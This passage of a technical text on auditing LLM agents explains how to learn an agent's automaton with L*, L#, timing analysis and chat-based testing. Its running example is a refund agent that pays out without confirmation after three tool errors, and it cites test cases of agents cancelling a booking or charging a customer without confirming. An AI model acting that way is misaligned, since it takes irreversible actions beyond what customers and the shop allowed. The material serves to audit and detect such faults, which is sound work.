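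Parallel tool calls cause a different error. Suppose the agent starts an order lookup and a stock check together, and the stock check returns after 29 seconds while the lookup times out after 30. The *error* comes one second after the previous event, so in a real-time automaton it looks like a quick failure. Using the call identifiers to measure each result's delay from its own call fixes this without a second clock. The order of the results can also cause errors in the learned automaton, since four parallel calls can finish in 24 different orders. If the harness waits for all the results before it calls the model, the auditor can sort them into a fixed order, unless the agent behaves differently depending on which result came first.

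Clocks on different servers rarely agree exactly. If the database host's clock runs five seconds ahead of the shop's, a quick failure appears to take five seconds and a 30-second timeout appears to take 35. A constant error only moves the boundary between short and long delays, but correcting the clock halfway through the log splits one group of delays into two. Results that seem to arrive before their calls are a clear sign of the problem, as is a jump in all delays on one date. The simplest remedy is to take the call and result timestamps from the same machine.

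Some logging software writes a line only when a call finishes. In the timeout sessions, LOOKUP then appears 30 seconds late, immediately before its *error*. A learner would place the split on the wrong transition, and the resulting automaton would show the agent sometimes waiting half a minute before looking up an order. If calls and results have almost identical timestamps, even for tools known to be slow, the software probably logs calls this way. If the log also records each call's duration, the auditor can subtract it from the timestamp to recover the start time.

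### Testing whether a split is real

RTI+ tries every boundary and keeps the best, so the chance of a false split can be well above 5%. Verwer accepts some unnecessary splits because they add states without changing the behaviour that the model describes. But an unnecessary split can lead an auditor to report a false finding.

A shuffling test accounts for the number of boundaries tried. The auditor randomly reassigns the 40 delays among the 40 errors, finds the best split again, and repeats this a few thousand times. If shuffled data often give a split as good as the original, the original split is probably due to chance. Chance is almost certainly not the explanation here, because the ten questions would fall on exactly the ten longest delays only about once in 850 million shuffles. But if all ten timeouts came from one outage, the auditor should also check the split on sessions from other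 days.

Predictive accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. Verwer estimated the true automaton's probabilities from 1,000 or 2,000 artificial traces and compared its predictions with those of a single-state model. The true automaton predicted new traces better in about 65% of cases with two symbols, in 6% with four, and never with eight. Its structure was correct, but there was too little data to estimate its many probabilities well.

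If the shop cooperates, an experiment is better than any of these statistics. The auditor delays the database's answer by 10, 20, 29 and 31 seconds, several times each and at different hours. If, regardless of load, the agent retries after the three shorter delays and asks after the 31-second one, the split is real and the boundary lies between 29 and 31 seconds.

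## How L* learns an automaton by asking questions

A shop that lets an auditor delay its database's answers could also let the auditor choose them. Suppose a test program simulates both the customer and the order database, and can send the refund agent *request*, *eligible*, *error* and *yes* in any order. The auditor no longer has to wait for three failed lookups in a row, but needs a method for choosing what to send. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced the standard one, L*.

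In L*, a learner asks a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner chooses an input sequence and the teacher says whether the DFA accepts or rejects it. For a Mealy machine, the teacher instead gives the sequence of outputs, so this is also called an output query. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole automaton. The teacher either answers "yes" or gives a counterexample, an input sequence on which the proposed automaton and the real system differ.

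In an audit, the test program is the teacher. It answers an output query by resetting the agent to its start state, sending the inputs and recording the outputs. It can't directly answer an equivalence query, because it doesn't have the agent's automaton either, but for now we assume that someone can.

### The observation table

The learner keeps all the answers in an observation table. van Heerdt (2014), in *Efficient Inference of Mealy Machines*, sets out the version for Mealy machines:

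- The upper rows stand for a set S of input sequences, each of which leads the system to some state. S always includes the empty sequence.
- The lower rows stand for the same sequences with one more input added.
- The columns stand for a set E of experiments, which are input sequences to try from each of those states.
- Each cell holds the last output that the system gives after the row's sequence followed by the column's.

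Two sequences with different rows must lead to different states, by the Myhill-Nerode argument. If the rows are equal, the sequences may lead to the same state, or the experiments so far may not have separated them.

To turn the table into an automaton, the learner makes one state out of each distinct upper row. This works only if the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if every lower row also occurs among the upper rows. If a lower row does not, some transition would lead to a state that the automaton lacks, so the learner moves that row's sequence into S. The table is consistent if any two sequences in S with equal rows still have equal rows after the same input extends both. If they do not, one state would have two destinations for the same input, so the learner adds an experiment made of that input followed by the experiment on which the extended rows differ.

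### The first hypothesis

The usual starting point is an S with only the empty sequence and an E with every single input. On the refund agent, the first row reads LOOKUP, NONE, NONE, NONE. The row for *request* is different, so the table isn't closed and *request* moves up. Among its extensions, *request, eligible* has another new row and moves up too. Now the table is closed. It has 13 rows, and filling its 52 cells took 52 output queries. These are the three upper rows and the most interesting of the lower ones:

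| Sequence | *request* | *eligible* | *error* | *yes* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | LOOKUP | NONE | NONE | NONE |
| *request* | NONE | ASK | LOOKUP | NONE |
| *request, eligible* | NONE | NONE | NONE | REFUND |
| *request, error* (lower row) | NONE | ASK | LOOKUP | NONE |

The last row equals the second, so the learner treats the agent after one error as if no error had occurred. Its hypothesis has three states:

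| State | *request* | *eligible* | *error* | *yes* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | LOOKUP, pending | NONE, start | NONE, start | NONE, start |
| pending | NONE, pending | ASK, waiting | **LOOKUP, pending** | NONE, pending |
| waiting | NONE, waiting | NONE, waiting | NONE, waiting | REFUND, start |

The bold cell marks a loop in which the agent retries forever. This automaton is the same as that of an agent without the defect, and it is consistent with all 52 answers.

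van Heerdt's own version starts with no experiments at all, which saves output queries. On the refund agent its first hypothesis would have a single state that answers every *request* with LOOKUP, and the learner would need a counterexample just to find out that the agent ever asks for confirmation. An auditor can get output queries answered far more easily than equivalence queries, so the larger starting table is the better bargain.

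### One counterexample, two new states

The learner submits the three-state automaton, and the teacher returns the counterexample *request, error, error, error*. The hypothesis predicts LOOKUP as the last output, but the agent produces REFUND. Angluin's rule is to add the counterexample and all its beginnings to S. The rows for *request* and *request, error* are now both in the upper part and still equal. But adding an *error* to each gives *request, error* and *request, error, error*, and these respond differently to the next *error*, with LOOKUP and REFUND. The table is inconsistent, so *error, error* becomes a fifth experiment:

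| Sequence in S | *request* | *eligible* | *error* | *yes* | *error, error* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | LOOKUP | NONE | NONE | NONE | NONE |
| *request* | NONE | ASK | LOOKUP | NONE | LOOKUP |
| *request, error* | NONE | ASK | LOOKUP | NONE | REFUND |
| *request, error, error* | NONE | ASK | REFUND | NONE | NONE |
| *request, eligible* | NONE | NONE | NONE | REFUND | NONE |
| *request, error, error, error* | LOOKUP | NONE | NONE | NONE | NONE |

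The first and last rows are equal, because the agent returns to its start state after the refund. That leaves five distinct rows, one for each of the agent's true states. The table is closed and consistent, and the next equivalence query returns "yes". The run took 119 different output queries, two equivalence queries and one counterexample.

Whether the learner needs the counterexample depends on how many inputs it takes to trigger the defect. If the fallback paid out at the second error instead of the third, the lower row for *request, error* would be NONE, ASK, REFUND, NONE. No upper row matches that, so the learner would add a fourth state, and its first hypothesis would include the defect. The table covers only two inputs beyond each sequence in S, one from the extension and one from the experiment, and the third error comes one input later.

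Longer experiments extend this range but add columns to the table. With every sequence of up to two inputs as an experiment, the table would have 20 columns and reveal the fallback at the third error. Detecting a fallback at the sixth error would require all sequences of up to five inputs, or 1,364 columns.

### Why the algorithm ends with the right automaton

Suppose the agent behaves like a Mealy machine whose smallest version has n states, and the teacher answers every query truthfully. L* then stops after finitely many queries and returns that smallest machine. van Heerdt's proof rests on a count of distinct upper rows:

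1. Different rows mean different states, so there are never more than n distinct rows.
2. Each repair to the table adds at least one. An unclosed table gains a row that was not in the upper part before, and an inconsistent one gains an experiment that splits two equal rows.
3. Each counterexample adds at least one as well.

The third point holds because a hypothesis from a closed and consistent table is the smallest automaton that agrees with the table, and any different automaton that agrees must have more states. The learner never discards an answer, so its new hypothesis after a counterexample still agrees with the old table. The new hypothesis also classifies the counterexample correctly, which the old one did not, so the two differ and the new one must have more states.

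The hypothesis starts with at least one state and can't have more than n. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so the teacher can return at most n − 1 counterexamples. The refund agent's first hypothesis already had three of the five states, so the teacher could return at most two.

The theorem does not cover an agent that keeps an unlimited count of something, since such an agent needs infinitely many states. Wissmann (2026) remarks in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* that in such cases the teacher can always find a longer counterexample, however large the hypothesis grows.

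### What the Lean proof separates

The theorem assumes a teacher that never wrongly says "yes", which is the assumption an auditor is least able to meet. In November 2026 Mascherbauer and Aichernig published the first machine-checked proof of the classical L* algorithm, in the proof language Lean, and it shows how much of the theorem survives without that assumption. The proof is about an L* program that can actually run. It separates the teacher's duties into two:

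| What the teacher guarantees | What follows |
|---|---|
| Every counterexample is genuine | L* terminates, and its result has no more states than the true minimal automaton |
| It also says "yes" only to correct automata | The result is the true minimal automaton |

Both lines also assume that some finite automaton describes the system. The definition of a teacher already includes determinism, so it isn't listed as a separate condition. The teacher answers membership queries according to a function from sequences to yes or no, so the same query always gets the same answer.

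A test program acting as the teacher can guarantee that its counterexamples are genuine, since it has recorded the agent departing from the hypothesis, but it can't guarantee that no others exist. In Mascherbauer and Aichernig's example, the teacher tries 500 random words of length 10 for each equivalence query and answers "yes" if none of them exposes a difference.

The Lean proof covers only DFAs, but the bound on states also holds for Mealy machines because point 1 above doesn't depend on how equivalence queries are answered.

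In an audit, incomplete testing can therefore miss states but can't add false ones. If the tests never include three errors in a row, the auditor gets the three-state automaton. Each of its states is real, and for any two of them the auditor can point to an experiment in which the agent responded differently in the two states. This holds only if the answers are reliable, because chance deviations can add states, as they can in state merging.

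Transitions lack this protection. The agent has no endless retry loop like the one in the three-state automaton, and here that false loop hides a violation. A false path can also show a violation that the agent would never commit. For example, the variant that pays at the second error might run in a harness that allows one such payment per conversation. After the payment, the agent responds to each single input as it did at the start, so L* treats the two situations as one state. The automaton then shows a customer repeatedly collecting unconfirmed refunds, although the agent would pay only once. The auditor can avoid reporting this by first running the suspicious path on the agent, which takes one session.

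Mascherbauer and Aichernig's test run shows another way to use an incomplete teacher. They had L* learn the language of words with an even number of *a*s and an even number of *b*s. The random tests produced two counterexamples, *bb* and *bab*, and the learner stopped at four states. Random testing couldn't establish that this result was correct, but the language was known to have a four-state automaton, and the proof implies that a learned automaton with at least that many states must be the right one. So if the developer could show that the refund agent has at most five states, a five-state result would need no further testing, and a three-state result would be missing at most two states.

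### Why the counterexample matters so much

Wissmann proved that no algorithm can learn DFAs with a polynomial number of queries if the teacher only tells the auditor whether the automaton is right. The proof has been machine-checked in the proof assistant Agda.

Imagine an agent that works like a combination lock, answering NONE to everything except one secret sequence of ten inputs, which produces a refund. With four possible inputs there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, candidate sequences. The automaton has only 11 states, one for each number of correct inputs from zero to nine and one for having made a mistake. Each output query that fails rules out a single combination. If the learner proposes an automaton that never gives a refund and the teacher answers only "no", the learner finds out only that a combination exists. A counterexample would reveal the combination itself. The polynomial query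 count for L* therefore leaves out the hardest part of the search, which the teacher does. Angluin also proved that equivalence queries with counterexamples aren't enough for a polynomial-time learner without membership queries.

The refund agent's defect is a small lock with the combination *request, error, error, error*.

### How many questions it takes

Let k be the number of inputs, n the number of states and m the length of the longest counterexample. L* may need on the order of kn²m output queries. Each of up to n counterexamples can add m sequences to S, and each sequence brings k extensions, so the table can grow to about knm rows. The learner runs up to about n experiments on each row. Most of these rows are redundant, because most prefixes of a long counterexample lead to states already in the table.

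Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found a way to use a counterexample without adding all its prefixes to S. A counterexample must contain a step where the hypothesis moves to the wrong state, and a binary search can locate it. At each stage, the learner replaces the first part of the counterexample with the table's sequence for the state the hypothesis reaches after that part, and checks whether the agent's last output changes. On *request, error, error, error*, the search ends with the experiment *error, error*, and the learner adds only this column. The new column exposes two unclosed rows, one after the other, and closing them gives the five states. The run takes 100 different output queries instead of 119. The saving is much larger with a random counterexample of 50 inputs, where Angluin's rule could add 50 sequences to S and the search takes about six queries.

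This shortcut can produce a hypothesis that contradicts the learner's own table. Van Heerdt treats the contradiction as a counterexample, which the learner can use without asking the teacher anything.

Two newer algorithms are designed to ask fewer questions. TTT, which Malte Isberner, Falk Howar and Bernhard Steffen published in 2014, stores its experiments in a decision tree instead of a table. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduced L#, which works directly on a tree of all the sessions so far, much like the prefix tree in state merging. Two nodes are "apart" if the learner has tried the same inputs from both and seen different outputs. The learner keeps a set of nodes, called the basis, that are all apart from one another and so must be different states. To find out which basis state a node just outside the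 basis could match, the learner starts from that node and runs an input sequence that separates two basis states. The output must differ from that of at least one of the two, so every test rules out a candidate.

Both need on the order of kn² + n log m queries. There are kn transitions to place, each takes at most about n tests, and each of up to n counterexamples takes a binary search. The difference grows quickly with the size of the agent, as these figures without constant factors show:

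| Algorithm | Order of growth | k = 4, n = 5, m = 4 | k = 20, n = 50, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* | kn²m | 400 | 5,000,000 |
| TTT and L# | kn² + n log m | 110 | about 50,300 |

For L#, Wissmann verified an exact upper limit that includes the equivalence queries:

(k + 1) · n · (n + 1) + (n + 1) · ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1

This gives 163 queries for the refund agent and 53,908 for the larger one. At a minute per session, querying the larger agent would take 37 days. Vaandrager and colleagues also count individual inputs, because total time depends more on them than on the number of queries. There can be up to m times as many inputs as queries, and each input to an agent usually requires at least one call to a language model.

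Because L# makes fewer queries, it is also less likely to find a defect by accident. Suppose its basis already contains the start, *request* and *request, eligible*, and it has to place *request, error*. The agent ignores a further *request* there, so it can't be at the start, and it answers *eligible* with ASK, so it can't be waiting for confirmation. L# can conclude that the lookup is still pending without sending a second error. If the fallback paid out at the second error, the table of L* would reveal it without a counterexample, while L# might need one, depending on which tests it ran. An auditor who is looking for defects and has time for the extra sessions therefore has some reason to prefer L*.

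Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of queries. Fica and Otop let the learner use rewriting rules that declare two sequences interchangeable, which cut queries substantially in their experiments. For the refund agent, a correct rule is that two *requests* in a row have the same effect as one. A plausible but wrong rule is that two *errors* in a row have the same effect as one. With that rule, the learner would infer its answer about the third error from the second and never make the query that exposes the defect. Fica and Otop warn that wrong advice can prevent the learner from finding the right automaton. An auditor should be particularly careful with advice from the developer, who presumably believes that the agent works.

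### Language models as learners

Instead of running these algorithms, an auditor could have a language model question the agent and draw the automaton. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this. They generated 80 random DFAs over two symbols, 20 in each of four size groups, and gave six models one tool for membership queries and another for equivalence queries. The teacher was complete and returned short counterexamples. Each model could make up to twice as many queries as the better of L* and TTT needed on the same automaton.

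L* and TTT identified all 80 automata. The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 85% of those with four or five states, but no model identified more than 25% of those with eight or nine. The three models that ran without a reasoning mode failed on every automaton with four or more states. On the automata with eight or nine states, Gemini's successful runs took an average of 45.8% more queries than TTT, but that average covers at most five runs because so few succeeded.

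Menaged and colleagues ran passive learners, including RPNI and EDSM, on the words collected in each failed run to see what went wrong. If any learner could infer the automaton, the model had gathered enough evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion, and if none could, it had asked the wrong questions. Every model failed in both ways, but the weaker ones failed mostly by asking the wrong questions. The models also wasted more queries as the sessions went on, by repeating questions or proposing automata that earlier answers had ruled out. After about 60 steps, even the most careful model did this around 20% of the time.

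Some parts of the setup made the task harder for the models. The software carried only queries and answers from one step to the next, so the models had to work without their earlier reasoning. They also had no tool for running code, which would have let them run L* itself. Stronger models have come out since the experiment in June 2026, so the success rates are probably out of date.

Two of the findings matter to an auditor even if newer models score much higher. In 92.5% of its runs, Gemini made more equivalence queries than the automaton had states, which L* and TTT never do. Equivalence queries are the hardest ones for an auditor to get answered. Gemini's hypotheses also didn't grow steadily in any run, whereas the classic algorithms make each new hypothesis larger than the last. A language model can propose a state that no observation supports, so the guarantee against invented states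 doesn't apply to an automaton it produces.

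## Putting L*'s questions to a deployed agent

Researchers have already used L* and its successors to infer automata of software without its developers' involvement. In *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten SSH servers followed a rule about the order of messages, much as an auditor would test the refund agent. Some of these researchers had earlier published an attack that inserts optional messages into the opening handshake between client and server. SSH vendors responded with a strict handshake, during which a server must close the connection if it receives any message the handshake doesn't need.

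The learning algorithm, TTT, chose sequences from an alphabet of 94 symbols. The symbols covered the messages that a client can send, some that only a server should send, and some that the standard leaves undefined. A program usually called a mapper translated each symbol into a real SSH message and each reply back into a symbol. The ten servers gave 33 automata because most of them support several variants of the handshake.

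Seven of the ten servers broke the rule. The worst was the server in Erlang's Open Telecom Platform, which is common in network devices. In its automaton, a request to open a channel changed the server's state before login, and a request to close the channel changed it back. Bäumer and colleagues investigated this by hand and found that the server ran commands from people who had never logged in, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.

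Learning the automaton of OpenSSH took 8,906 queries and 206 seconds. If each query to an agent took a one-minute session, the same number of queries would take about six days.

The SSH protocol already provides much of what learning requires. Its standards number the message types, so most of the alphabet exists before learning starts. A new connection resets the server almost instantly, and the same messages usually bring the same replies. Even so, for two servers and one variant of a third, learning never converged on an automaton, partly because repeated queries brought conflicting replies. Bäumer and colleagues stopped the learner after an hour and analysed its last hypothesis.

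But they ran the servers in their own laboratory, which an auditor of a deployed agent can't do. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, came closer to an audit by learning from live web servers whose software and settings they didn't know. They tried 7,337 domains and obtained 1,304 automata, so most domains yielded none. The automata revealed 11 domains where an attacker could bypass TLS's protection against handshake tampering.

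### Three positions

In *Model-Based Testing IoT Communication via Active Automata Learning* (2019), Tappler, Aichernig and Bloem list three operations that a learner of Mealy machines needs: a reset, an output query and an equivalence query. They used these operations on five servers for MQTT, a protocol for small connected devices, and found that four violated the standard. The conditions below concern the reset and the output query.

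Whether an auditor can meet them depends on the auditor's position. Suppose the shop buys the refund agent as a finished service from a vendor, who keeps the harness secret. A customer can only chat with the agent. The database host owns one tool and answers the agent's lookups. The shop reaches the agent through an API and can connect the agent to simulated tools instead of the real ones.

| Condition | Customer, chat only | Owner of one tool | Business with API and simulated tools |
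|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | New chat, but memory and account history remain | None, since customers start the sessions | Yes, if the vendor lets it clear the agent's memory |
| Choice of inputs | *request*, *yes* | *eligible*, *error* | All four |
| Visible outputs | ASK, REFUND | LOOKUP | All |
| Translator | Hard, free text both ways | Easy, structured data | Hard for chat, easy for tools |
| Finitely many states | Can't verify | Can't verify | Can't verify, but can limit session length |
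| Unchanged version | Can look for changes in style | Can look for changes in calls | Can repeat any test, or fix the version by contract |
| No real-world harm | Real refunds on own orders | Real customers affected | Yes |
| Permission and rate limits | Shop's terms and chat limits decide | Contract with the shop decides | API limits decide only how long it takes |

An auditor who has access only to the underlying language model and writes a new harness for it would be testing a different agent, which would lack the fallback that causes the unconfirmed refund.

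### Resetting an agent that remembers

Starting a new chat clears the conversation but may not fully reset the agent. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes memory within a task from memory carried from one task to the next, and a new chat is certain to clear only the first kind. The customer's account also keeps its history, so an agent might treat a customer's twentieth refund differently from the first, for example by passing it to a human.

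*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing chat agents, assumes that a reset also restores the data that the agent's tools read and change. A customer of a live shop cannot restore that data. A refunded order stays refunded, so the next query that leads to a refund needs another order. L* needed 119 queries for the refund agent, and a customer who bought and returned goods on that scale would soon look like a fraudster. Opening a new account for each query comes closest to a true reset, but that would also look like fraud.

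The shop can load a fresh copy of its simulated database before each query. To check whether the agent remembers anything else, the shop can run the same sequence several times in a row and then mix in other sequences. If the answers depend on earlier queries, the reset is incomplete.

### Choosing every input

A customer can't send the three *errors* that trigger the defect, but can sometimes influence a tool result indirectly. For instance, a made-up order number will probably make the lookup fail, but then there is no order to refund.

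The database host can return three errors in a row but never sees the refund. If an employee of the host is also a customer of the shop, however, the host can return errors for that employee's orders alone, while the employee types *request* and *yes* and watches for the refund. Together they control all four inputs and see all the outputs that matter, without the vendor's help. They would still need the shop's permission, since returning false errors on purpose presumably breaks the host's contract.

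A Mealy machine must also define an output for every input in every state, but a harness normally accepts a tool result only if a call is pending. In the refund agent's table, this rules out *eligible* and *error* in q0 and q4. The test program can fill in those four cells with NONE without contacting the agent. Maehren and colleagues similarly save queries by not sending symbols that can't reveal anything in a connection's current state.

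In six other cells, the customer writes while a lookup is pending. Many harnesses would hold the message until the lookup finishes. The agent would then receive the *error* before the *yes*, though the learner sent the *yes* first. A simulated tool can detect this by delaying its result until the message has arrived and recording what the agent does in the meantime.

### Seeing every output

A customer sees ASK and REFUND but sees nothing when the agent does a lookup. To treat this silence as an output, the test program has to decide how long to wait. Tappler and colleagues set a fixed time limit and recorded the symbol *Empty* if no message arrived in time. Maehren and colleagues first measured how quickly each server responded and set the limit accordingly.

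The same approach can work for an agent, but the time limit has to be long because a language model may reason for much longer at some times than at others. If the program stops waiting too early, it attributes the late reply to the next input, and the automaton gets a transition that the agent doesn't have.

Agents can also send several messages in response to one input. *Realizability for finite state reactive agents* proves that a finite-state machine can implement a deterministic behaviour exactly when the behaviour produces one output per input, each output depends only on the inputs so far, and its memory is finite. An agent that writes "let me check" and then calls the lookup tool breaks the first condition. Tappler and colleagues got around this by joining all the messages that arrived within the time limit into one symbol, sorted alphabetically so that network delays couldn't change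 it. They accepted that this loses information about order. That loss would be serious for the refund agent, because a refund followed by a question would look the same as a question followed by a refund, so the auditor should sort only messages whose order can't matter.

### Translating symbols into messages

SSH has one message type for each symbol, whereas a customer can ask for a refund in many ways. If the mapper always sends the same sentence, the results are easier to reproduce, but the automaton describes only how the agent responds to that sentence. Varying the wording makes the finding more general, but it also makes differences in the answers harder to explain, because either the wording or chance could have caused them. It makes sense to learn the automaton with fixed wording and then repeat the important sequences with other wordings.

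The mapper also has to keep track of orders, because a *request* must name one that exists and that the customer hasn't already returned. In the SSH study, the mapper had to guess whether a server had processed a message that arrived out of turn. When it guessed wrong, its later messages no longer matched the server's state, and the automaton gained extra states that came from the mapper. A mapper for the refund agent could make the same mistake by treating an order as open after the agent has refunded it.

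The mapper must also classify the agent's replies. "Shall I go ahead?" is clearly ASK, but "I can refund that for you" could be a question or an announcement. L* can handle a new output symbol during learning, provided that the labels of earlier replies don't change. This condition rules out the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, in which a language model generates the categories after processing all the traces. An auditor could still use that method on a first batch of sessions, freeze the categories and then start L*.

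Numeric inputs are easier for L* to handle than sentences. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) extends L* to inputs with infinitely many possible values. The transitions in these automata have conditions, such as that an amount is between 0 and 100. The algorithm tries a few concrete values, generalises them into intervals and corrects the intervals when it receives a counterexample. Irie, Waga and Suenaga prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm terminates and the number of equivalence queries grows linearly with the number of states.

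This would suit an agent that asks a manager to approve refunds above a certain amount. If the learner has tried only 50 and 200 dollars, it has to guess where the limit lies, and the teacher must find an amount for which the guess is wrong. Customer messages don't fit into intervals, so the auditor still has to divide them into categories by hand.

### Finitely many states

Whether a finite automaton can describe an agent depends on how the agent stores information. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a result for each of three kinds of memory, assuming that a finite alphabet can represent all tool arguments and results.

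| Memory that the harness allows | Possible traces | What follows for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | Regular language | A finite automaton can describe them |
| A stack of unfinished tasks | Context-free language | Nested tasks may need unlimited depth |
| An unlimited store, readable and writable anywhere | Recursively enumerable language | No algorithm can decide in general whether the agent reaches a given state |

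They illustrate this with an agent that must book a flight to London for under $500. In the simplest design, the agent chooses a destination, a date and a budget from limited lists, so a finite automaton suffices. In another, it can interrupt the booking to check a calendar and then resume, and subtasks may have their own subtasks. In the most powerful design, it can keep unlimited notes and reread them at any time.

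All three designs use the same tools, so one booking may not be enough for an outsider to tell them apart. Koohestani and colleagues base their classification on limits that someone can check in the harness, which the auditor can't see. Their theorem for bounded memory also covers only which traces are possible. An agent with finitely many states can still choose its next action at random, which L* doesn't allow.

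A system with bounded memory can still have many states, as the SSH study shows. When a client renegotiates its keys, the Bitvise server stores all other incoming messages and processes them afterwards. Every stored message created a new state, so the number of states exploded. Bäumer and colleagues solved this by having their test program close the connection as soon as the learner tried to renegotiate.

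If an agent keeps the whole conversation in its context, any earlier message could affect a later answer. The auditor can limit this by ending each session early, for instance after the first refund, but the resulting automaton would not cover a customer who makes a second request in the same chat.

### An unchanged version

L* combines all the agent's answers in one table, so the agent has to stay the same until the last query. A vendor can replace the language model or edit the prompt at any time without telling anyone. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained a model to judge whether two ordinary chats come from the same agent. For system prompts it hadn't seen in training, it reached an AUROC of 0.77 from a single pair of chats and 0.94 from 50 chats per agent. A customer could therefore check whether the agent has changed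 by comparing 50 chats from before the learning with 50 from after it.

The model scored 0.93 on public airline assistants, but that task was to distinguish different airlines, which is probably easier than detecting a small edit to one airline's prompt. The model also relies on how an agent writes, and the wording of the refund agent's replies could stay exactly the same if the vendor changed its fallback from the third error to the fourth.

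Repeating a few fixed sequences every day is a better check for such a change. The shop can include *request, error, error, error* among them, but the customer can't and so could miss the change no matter how many chats the comparison uses.

### Harm and permission

L* has to fill every cell of its table, so it sends sequences that no careful tester would choose. On a live service, each REFUND moves real money. If the database host returned false errors for ordinary customers, it would delay their requests and cause the refunds that the audit is meant to prevent.

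Maehren and colleagues took their domains from open bug-bounty programmes, whose operators generally welcome security research, and tried to limit the number of connections. A customer who wants to run L* needs similar permission, since a shop's terms of service may forbid automated chats. A cap on chats is also a bigger problem than a cap on protocol connections. At ten chats a day, the 119 queries for the refund agent would take twelve days, and the vendor could change the agent in that time.

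For the shop, rate limits affect only how long the work takes. Twenty parallel sessions would cut the 37 days of queries for the larger agent in the previous section to less than two, if each session has its own copy of the simulated database. The simulated tools should also return the real database's error messages word for word, because a language model may react differently to different wording.

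### What AgentEval finds through the chat alone

A customer can still learn a lot without L*. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, which largely the same team built before AdaT². Its two operations are *reset*, which starts a fresh session, and *invoke*, which sends one user message and returns the visible reply. AgentEval looks for faults at boundaries, the points where an agent must make a check, such as asking for confirmation, before it continues.

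Language models do most of the work, in four steps:

1. One model plans what to explore and another talks to the agent. Most agents get 12 sessions of at most six exchanges each. The banking agent, which offers more services, gets 16 sessions of at most ten.
2. A model reads all the sessions, invents labels for the agent's activities and labels each exchange. The program then builds a directly-follows model from the labels.
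3. A model writes up to 50 tests that replay normal tasks and up to 50 that disturb the conversation at a boundary, for example by asking for an action before its prerequisite.
4. A model carries out each test in a fresh session, and a separate judge reads only the conversation and returns pass, fail or inconclusive.

Lin and colleagues tried this five times on each of the four customer-service agents in τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-Bench. The average number of distinct boundaries covered by the boundary tests ranged from 38.8 for telecom to 46.0 for airline. Nobody has a list of all the boundaries, so coverage can't be given as a share of the total, and 50 tests can hardly cover more than 50 boundaries. Tests from a language model given the same sessions but no graph covered 9.6 fewer boundaries for airline but only 0.6 fewer for telecom, which is well within the variation between repetitions.

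Some of the faults closely resemble the one in the refund agent. In one test, a customer asked to cancel an airline booking worth $8,872. The agent cancelled it without asking for confirmation, so it was too late when the customer withdrew the request in the next message. On a live service, this test would have cancelled a real trip. The telecom agent charged a customer $4.00 for extra data when the customer had also asked what it would cost.

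The judge's verdicts need checking. A second language model with access to the agents' code and tool calls classified 81 failed boundary runs as real faults, but Lin and colleagues could confirm only 43 by hand. For the tests of normal tasks, they confirmed 43 of 69. Their reported average false-alarm rates of 0.01 to 0.07 are based on the second model's classification, so they leave out the runs that failed the manual check. A rough calculation from their averages gives about 115 fail verdicts on valid boundary tests, of which a little more than a third were right. All these verdicts come to about six failed conversations per repetition, which an auditor can easily read.

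Lin and colleagues also planted faults. On average, the tests caught 28 of 32 agents with a changed rule in their prompt and 17 of 29 with a faulty tool. But the researchers planted the faults where a test already existed, so these figures don't measure how often the program would find an unknown fault.

The later measurements in *AdaT²* are less favourable to AgentEval. AgentEval's tests found five of eight planted faults in the airline agent and two of eight in the retail agent. AdaT² found all eight in the airline agent and four in the retail agent, with more than three times as many tests. Lin and colleagues also report that 22–36% of AgentEval's tests checked for behaviour that the agent's own documents don't define. An agent can fail such a test just by not matching another language model's assumptions about sensible behaviour, so the failure hardly counts as an audit finding.

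Chat-only tests cannot detect some faults. For example, if a tool silently changes the amount of a refund and the agent reports the correct amount, the conversation shows no error.

### Does a conversational agent answer L*'s queries?

The AgentEval paper mentions automata learning only briefly, in its survey of related work, where Lin and colleagues write that a conversational target doesn't answer membership and equivalence queries. Their own interface suggests that it can answer membership queries. An output query consists of a *reset*, a series of *invokes* and a record of the replies, and AgentEval carries out these steps in every test. An SSH server doesn't answer equivalence queries either, so researchers replace them with tests.

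L* could even finish quickly on the refund agent through the chat. With the inputs *request* and *yes*, it needs ten output queries to find two states. In one, a *request* leads to ASK, and in the other, a *yes* leads to REFUND. Unless one of the ten sessions hits three errors, the automaton shows an agent that always asks before refunding. This correctly describes the agent together with a working database. The defect appears only when the database fails, and the customer's inputs can't make that happen.

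L* needs a stable alphabet and repeatable answers, and AgentEval provides neither. Its labels depend on which sessions the language model has read, so exploring the same agent again can produce different labels. The model that carries out a test also adapts its messages to the agent's replies, so repeating a test doesn't repeat the inputs. An auditor can solve both problems by fixing the labels and the wording of the messages in advance.

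The agent's own answers are harder to control. Lin and colleagues set all their language models to temperature 0, which is meant to minimise randomness, and ran the same tests five times on the same agents with planted faults. The number of faults caught still varied. In the banking agent, the tests caught a mean of 6.0 of the eight changed rules, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Some of this variation may come from the tester or the judge rather than the agent, but L* would treat any difference in the recorded output as a difference in the agent.

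## Learning an agent whose answers vary

A single deviant answer can make L* invent a state, and in an audit that state can look like a violation. Suppose the test program sends the refund agent *request, request, eligible*. The agent normally responds to the last input by asking the customer to confirm. This time the language model writes "Thanks, one moment", which the mapper encodes as NONE. The table then contains these rows:

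| Sequence | *request* | *eligible* | *error* | *yes* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *request* | NONE | ASK | LOOKUP | NONE |
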